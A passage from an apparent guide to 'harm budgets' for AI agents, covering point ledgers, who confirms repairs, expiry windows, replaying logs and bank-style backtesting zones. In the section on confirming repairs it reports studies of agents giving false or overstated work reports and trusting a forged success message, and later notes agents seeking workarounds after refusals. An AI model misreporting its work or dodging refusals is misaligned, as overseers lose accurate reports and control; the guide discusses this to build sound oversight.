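For the repair, *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) proposes software that logs the agent's actions and undoes them in reverse order. The software doesn't rely on the model to work out what to undo, because models can make mistakes about that too. Whoever confirms the repair can also use the log as a checklist.

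A repair often undoes only part of the harm. If a bad cloud setting exposed a customer record, closing the server can return the 3 points charged for the setting, but the 5 points for the record stay charged. *AI Resilience Part 5*, from the data recovery software vendor HYCU, describes an agent that wrongly downgrades a large sales opportunity. The company's forecast changes, and another program moves staff to other projects. Correcting the sales record doesn't by itself correct the forecast or bring back the staff. If the charge was 3 points, one for each system, the correction returns 1.

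US mining law also returns money in stages. According to OSMRE, the federal mining regulator, a mining company has to post a bond large enough for the government to restore the land if the company doesn't. Under the U.S. Code's *Release of performance bonds or deposits*, the authority may release 60% of the bond once it is satisfied that the company has refilled and reshaped the land and controlled its drainage. The rest depends on later stages, including replanting. A company asking for a release had to describe the work in a newspaper advertisement, which let neighbours learn of the claim and dispute it (OSMRE, 1991). An operator could likewise tell affected customers what it has repaired and ask whether anything is still wrong.

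Refunds should go to the 14-day ledger but not to the task or daily limits. Otherwise, an agent could break and repair the same setting twenty times a day without having more than 3 points in any ledger. The outstanding harm would be small, but the agent would clearly be malfunctioning.

### Who may confirm a repair

The agent that made the mistake shouldn't confirm its own repair. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 of coding agents' reports to developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In one conversation, an agent said it had fixed a database with missing tables. It had changed the code, but its routine discarded every database command because each one began with a comment. The user discovered this only after restarting the server and getting the same errors. If the ledger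 had been updated based on the agent's report, the agent would have regained points for a repair that did nothing.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on reviewing sets of files and found a similar problem. In 67.9% of runs, the agent didn't look at every file. In 80.4% of those runs, its report claimed a full review or didn't mention the skipped files.

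A second agent isn't a safe replacement for the first. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to delegate work to others, the agents covered more files, but most reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading. That experiment tested delegation rather than independent checking, so a separate checker might do better, but an operator shouldn't rely on one alone until someone has tested it.

An agent may also pass on false information it has received. In a test described in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success message, and declared the task finished without checking the order's status.

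The evidence should therefore come from the system that holds the result. Mohammadi would compare charges with settlement receipts, which show how much money came back. For a cloud setting, a script outside the agent's control can read the current configuration and search the access log. Software can approve simple refunds based on this evidence, but a person should judge repairs that depend on what customers know or did.

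Automated checks of reports can help that person decide where to look first. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares an agent's report with the record of its work. It scored 93% on a measure that gives faithful and unfaithful reports equal weight, about 13 percentage points higher than simply prompting the same model. But it checks the report only against the agent's records, which may also contain a forged success message.

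### Allowing more work before the repair is finished

When an agent has urgent work and the repair will take days, staff may be tempted to confirm the repair early, which would hide harm that is still going on. A separate allowance for the urgent work avoids this.

In Mohammadi's simulation, approvals restored work to 93% after a burst but added $75,000 of recorded exposure, or 30% of the tolerance. The design charges such exposure to a separate account and leaves the ordinary budget unchanged.

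The simulation counts a run as exceeding the tolerance only if unapproved losses exceed it. Approved exceptions also harm customers, so an operator should include them in outstanding harm. If the example company's 14-day and lifetime ledgers are both full, outstanding harm is already at the company's limit of 60 points, and any exception would exceed it. The approver should see the total outstanding harm and have a fixed number of approvals, since unlimited approvals would make the budget meaningless.

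### Releasing charges by time or on proof

Letting charges expire on a schedule takes no staff time and works even during holidays, but the software may release a charge while the harm continues. Requiring proof that the harm has ended prevents this but takes staff time. In Yang and colleagues' study, dealing with a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity, not counting the time users spent reading and replying.

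Suppose a staff member needs 15 minutes to check whether the harm from a wrong email has ended. Checking 14 such emails takes three and a half hours and returns at most 14 points to the agent's budget, enough for 700 ordinary emails at the average charge. The checks may be worthwhile if the agent is close to its cap. If it has used only 10 of its 40 points, the company can let the charges expire.

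Confirming a repair can also take longer than making it. If an engineer fixes a setting on Friday evening and the only person who can confirm it returns on Monday, the agent loses a weekend's work. The delay is worse if nobody is responsible for approving the refund. It can then block work indefinitely, like the suspicion score in Wu and colleagues' tests, which never faded.

When an agent has run out of budget, the people waiting for it will press the checker to approve repairs. The company can limit this by having someone else recheck a random sample. If 2 of 20 repairs turn out to have failed, the company should restore those charges and hold about 10% of its other recent refunds in reserve, which is 3 points if those refunds total 30.

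The end of some harms is impossible to verify. A customer who never replies to a correction may have read it or may still be misinformed, so the company has to rely on how long similar harms have lasted. With leaked data, silence is even less informative, because nobody can show that every stranger has deleted their copy. The example company could use these rules:

| Harm | When the charge leaves the ledger |
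|---|---|
| Bad cloud setting | When the logs show that engineers have fixed it and no outsider got in |
| Wrong payment | When the money is back, except for any fee or other loss that remains |
| Wrong email | After 14 days, or earlier if the customer confirms that the problem is over |
| Exposed customer record | Never |

The charge for an email lasts 14 days only because the company doesn't know when the harm ends. If a customer's complaint is still open on day 14, the company knows the harm hasn't ended, and the charge should stay until it has.

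## Testing a window on past records and revising it

The rules so far give the example company a 14-day window for wrong emails, but they depend on estimates of how long harms last. The company can check the window by applying several candidate lengths to its past records and comparing what the ledger would have shown under each with the harm that was outstanding at the time.

### Replaying the action log

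Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a replay for testing how a company schedules its agents' work. Software takes the recorded requests in their original order and applies a different scheduling rule, so every rule faces the same workload. Jarmak carried the method over from other fields and cites no controlled test of it on agents. It suits a harm budget because the company only has to recalculate a ledger and doesn't have to run the agent again:

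1. Export every action the agent requested, with its time, its charge and whether the software allowed it.
2. For each incident, look up when the agent acted, when staff found the mistake and when the harm ended.
3. Add up the harm outstanding on each day.
4. Recalculate the ledger for the same days under each candidate window, and mark the requests it would have refused.
5. Compare the ledger with the outstanding harm.

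The company should first test the software on made-up cases with known answers, such as a request that arrives just as a charge expires. It should decide beforehand which results would make it change the window. Jarmak recommends including simple rules in the comparison. In a replay of eleven weeks of agent traffic, a formula with four factors performed within 0.1% of plain priority order. Similarly, the company should use a complicated set of half-lives only if it performs better than a plain 14-day window.

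The company can measure how badly a window fits in two ways. The *forgotten share* is the share of outstanding harm, measured in point-days, whose charges had already expired. The *needless share* is the share of refused actions that would have stayed within the company's tolerance, given the harm outstanding at the time. A short window tends to raise the forgotten share, and a long one tends to raise the needless share.

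### A log of ten incidents

Suppose the company has 60 days of records. It tests a single ledger for harm that ends, with a cap and a tolerance of 40 points. It leaves out the task and daily limits. Each charge starts on the day staff find the mistake.

| Incident | Mistake | Points | Agent acted | Staff found it | Last day it mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong emails | 6 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 18 |
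| 2 | Bad cloud setting | 3 | Day 4 | Day 4 | Day 4 |
| 3 | Wrong emails | 9 | Day 7 | Day 9 | Day 20 |
| 4 | Wrong emails | 9 | Day 10 | Day 10 | Day 16 |
| 5 | Bad cloud setting | 3 | Day 19 | Day 19 | Day 20 |
| 6 | Wrong emails | 2 | Day 24 | Day 26 | Day 29 |
| 7 | Wrong email | 1 | Day 31 | Day 45 | Day 50 |
| 8 | Wrong emails | 3 | Day 36 | Day 37 | Still open on day 60 |
| 9 | Bad cloud setting | 3 | Day 48 | Day 48 | Day 48 |
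| 10 | Wrong email | 1 | Day 55 | Day 56 | Day 57 |

Every fifth day, the agent also moves a batch of customer records. The software reserves 20 points in case the job goes wrong, so it blocks the job if the ledger already holds more than 20 points. All 12 jobs went well and the software cancelled each reservation the same day, so blocking a job wouldn't have changed the harm recorded in the log.

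The ten incidents add up to 413 point-days of harm. Of these, 46 (11%) accrued before staff found the mistakes. No window can record that part, so the company needs a reserve for undiscovered harm.

| Result | 1-day window | 14-day window | 60-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten share | 79% (327 point-days) | 10% (42 point-days) | 0% |
| Jobs refused | 0 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Needless share | No refusals | 1 of 3 | 9 of 11 |
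| Jobs allowed without enough room | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The outstanding harm was 24 points on both day 10 and day 15. The 1-day window would have allowed the jobs on those days, and a failure could have brought the total to 44. The 60-day window would have refused both jobs and every later one, including the job on day 30, when no harm was outstanding.

The 14-day window fits best. Its one needless refusal came on day 20, when the ledger stood at 21 points and outstanding harm at 12. If charges for cloud settings had expired after one day, the ledger would have stood at 18 and the job could have gone ahead, but there would have been 3 more forgotten point-days. The window's 42 forgotten point-days came from incidents 1 and 8, which were still open when their charges expired. The company would have kept those charges if it had followed the rule of holding a charge while a complaint is open.

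The comparison puts the 1-day window at a disadvantage because a short window normally needs a smaller cap. A cap of about 2.9 points would keep 14-day harm within 40, but the software would have refused all 12 jobs, ten of them needlessly. The company should therefore replay each window with the cap it would use for that window.

#### What the replay leaves out

A refusal can change what an agent does next. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a survey and interview study of how software practitioners grant permissions to coding assistants, notes that agents look for another way to do a task after a refusal. An agent that can't move 1,000 records at once may try ten batches of 100, and the old log doesn't contain those attempts.

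A log from a period with a strict budget also has no record of the harm that refused actions would have done. *G-CARB* (2026) avoids this gap by adjusting its harm ledger on 984 test episodes per model in which nothing stopped the agent. A company can't let an agent run unstopped with real customers, but it can set aside the latest weeks of its log while choosing a window, then test its choice on them. Next, it can have the software calculate which actions the new window would refuse, without enforcing those refusals, and then enforce the window on one project. Jarmak recommends the same stages for a new scheduling rule.

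The replay should check the charges as well as the window. *CASEL* (2026) describes safety software that can add a harm ledger when the agent runs. The ledger limits expected harm only if every charge is at least as large as the expected harm of its action. If the company sets the charge for each email at half the harm the email does to customers, even a perfectly chosen window will show only half of that harm.

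### Warning signs between replays

Staff have to look for signs that a window is too short, because people complain only when it is too long and the agent refuses work they need. Similarly, only overcharging was visible in Mohammadi's simulation.

| Sign | What it may mean | Another explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges bunch just after a reset | Too short | The work itself arrives then, like invoices on the first of the month | See whether requests also bunch when the agent had budget left before the reset |
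| New incidents start while old ones are open | Too short | The agent has more work, or repairs have slowed down | Compare incidents per 1,000 actions, and repair times, with earlier months |
| Staff find old mistakes that have no charge in the ledger | Too short | Detection is slow, or staff date charges from the action | Compare the dates of action, discovery and entry |
| The software refuses actions with nothing outstanding | Too long | Nobody has found the harm yet | Recheck a random sample of recent actions |
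| Staff override more refusals | Too long | Staff have stopped reading the requests | Have someone else review a sample of the overrides |

Incident 7 shows why an empty incident list can mislead. On day 35, the company would have thought nothing was outstanding, because staff didn't find the wrong email until day 45.

Bunching can come from the type of window as well as its length. Codemia's *SLOs and Error Budgets in Practice* describes a software team whose error budget reset each calendar month. A bad release in the first week used up much of the budget, so the team stopped releasing changes. On the first of the next month it released the whole backlog at once, and outages clustered there. Part of the fix was a rolling 30-day window, about as long as the old one. This is one practitioner's anecdote, but it suggests trying a rolling window before a longer one.

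Rising overrides are the hardest sign to interpret. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, 80 of which involved actions that users had let through automatically. Some users did this because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who reviewed code from more than one agent. Their approval rates rose over time by 8.7 to 9.8 percentage points for three agents, which suggests that the reviewers had changed rather than that one agent had improved. The rate fell by 10.3 points for a fourth agent, but that figure comes from only ten reviewer-agent pairs.

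A company therefore shouldn't shorten a window merely because managers approve nearly everything it blocks. It should look up how much harm was outstanding at each override. If the amount was usually well below the company's limit, the window is probably too long. If it wasn't, the managers are approving harm that the company had decided not to tolerate.

### Why ten incidents prove little

Incident 8 accounts for 30 of the 42 point-days that the 14-day window dropped. Without it, the dropped share would be 4% instead of 10%. One customer who takes months to answer can therefore change the result more than any adjustment to the window.

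Long cases vary most from one sample to the next. *Bounded Loops* (2026) measured twice how long coding agents took per turn. The 75th percentile was 72.5 seconds both times, but the longest turn rose from 177.6 to 270.6 seconds. The paper treats the longest turns as noise and bases its time limit on the 75th percentile. That is reasonable for a time limit, but a harm budget can't leave out the longest cases, because they may account for most of the harm.

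A clean record doesn't prove that the window is long enough, either. Losses never exceeded the tolerance in 300 runs of Mohammadi's main simulation, but the 95% upper bound on the chance of an overrun was still 1.3%. By the same method, if none of ten harms outlasts its charge, the true share that do could still be as high as 28%.

Google has two remedies for services with too few requests to judge, and both work for agents with some care. The first is to combine related services, and a company can likewise pool incidents from several agents if they use the same tools and the same people repair their mistakes. The second is to add artificial traffic. For agents, staff can plant known mistakes in a test system and measure how long reviewers take to find them, although this won't show how long a real customer stays misinformed.

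### How many breaches should force a change

Bank supervisors make a similar judgement about banks' risk models. A bank's model estimates a daily loss that trading should exceed on only one day in a hundred. Supervisors count the *exceptions*, the days with a larger loss, over 250 trading days. An accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international standards for banks, sorts the results into three zones and uses them to set a multiplier. A higher multiplier means the bank must hold more capital.

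| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Capital multiplier | Supervisor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 | Usually none |
| Amber | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92 | A higher capital requirement |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | An automatic increase, or a ban on using the model |

The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains why a single threshold is inadequate. If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would wrongly reject 10.8% of accurate models and still accept 12.8% of models that cover only 97% of days instead of 99%. Raising the threshold to seven would cut wrongful rejections to 1.4%, but supervisors would then accept 37.5% of the models with 97% coverage. The framework therefore includes an amber zone, in which supervisors can ask for more evidence.

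A harm budget can use the same method. Suppose the company chose its window to cover 95% of harms and counts a *breach* whenever a harm outlasts its charge. The amber zone starts at the smallest number *k* for which an accurate window would produce *k* or fewer breaches at least 95% of the time. The red zone starts where that probability reaches 99.99%. The last column shows how often a window that covers only 80% of harms would still be in the green zone.

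| Incidents | Amber starts at | Red starts at | Chance that an 80% window looks green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 breaches | 4 breaches | 38% |
| 20 | 3 breaches | 6 breaches | 21% |
| 50 | 5 breaches | 10 breaches | 2% |

The log of ten incidents has two breaches under the 14-day window, so it falls in the amber zone. An accurate window would have two or more breaches in ten incidents about 9% of the time. At ten incidents every 60 days, the company would need ten months to collect 50, while a bank gets a new observation every trading day.

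The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), an earlier version of the rules, put the burden of proof on the bank when its result fell in the amber zone. A company can likewise lengthen the window after an amber result unless the team can show that the current length is sound, and lengthen it immediately after a red one. The 1996 framework also suggested testing parts of the bank separately to find the source of a problem. In the example, both breaches came from emails, so the company has no reason to change the expiry for cloud settings.

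Two further banking rules are useful:

- **Missing data count as an exception.** If nobody recorded when a harm ended, the company should count a breach, which gives staff a reason to keep the records.
- **The bank explains every exception.** The cause might be faulty data, an imprecise model or bad luck, and each calls for a different response.

The zones treat exceptions as independent. The 1996 framework allowed for the possibility that one sudden change in the markets could cause many exceptions, in which case the right response might be to update the model quickly. But it allowed this excuse only in extraordinary circumstances. If six email harms outlast their charges because the support desk closed for a week, the company has one problem to fix rather than six, but it still needs to ask whether the desk will close again.

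### Starting without any records

A new agent has no incidents to replay. Google advises teams setting their first reliability target that it doesn't have to be correct, as long as they start measuring and have a way to improve it. The same advice works for a window if the first guess is long, because staff will notice a window that is too long. These starting values are judgements based on common deadlines, and the company should replace them as records arrive:

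| Harm | First window | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A change that staff can restore from a saved copy | 7 days | Includes a weekend and one weekly review |
| A wrong message | 30 days | Gives most recipients a monthly bill or report that may reveal the mistake |
| A wrong payment | 90 days | Allows a month for the statement and 60 days to dispute it |
| Disclosed personal data | No expiry | Nobody can recall the data |

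The company should also start with charges at the high end of the harm each action might do, as Mohammadi proposes, and have a person approve any action that doesn't fit within the budget. It should review these guesses after 20 incidents or three months, whichever comes first. Until then, staff should keep following incidents whose charges have expired.

### Changes that call for a new estimate

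*CENTRY* (2026), a framework for estimating AI risk over time, points out that a model's risk can change with its data, computing resources or deployment. A window that passed last year's test may therefore fail after such a change, even if nobody thought the change affected the budget.

| Change | What to estimate again |
|---|---|
| A new tool | How long its mistakes last, with a starting value until there are records |
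| A faster agent, or more agents | How many mistakes can happen before anyone notices, and how long repairs take when many arrive at once |
| Better backups or a longer undo period | Repair time, which may allow a shorter window |
| Slower detection, for example after the company stops its evening reviews | Detection delay, the reserve for undiscovered harm, and how many mistakes staff now find after a repair deadline |

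The company can keep its figures for the parts of persistence that a change didn't affect.

If an agent that sent 100 emails a day now sends 1,000, and staff still take two days to notice a bad template, a mistake reaches ten times as many customers. The increase in speed is easy to overlook because each wrong email matters for just as long as before. The company should then lower the daily cap or review the agent's work more often, because a longer window wouldn't stop the first batch of bad emails.
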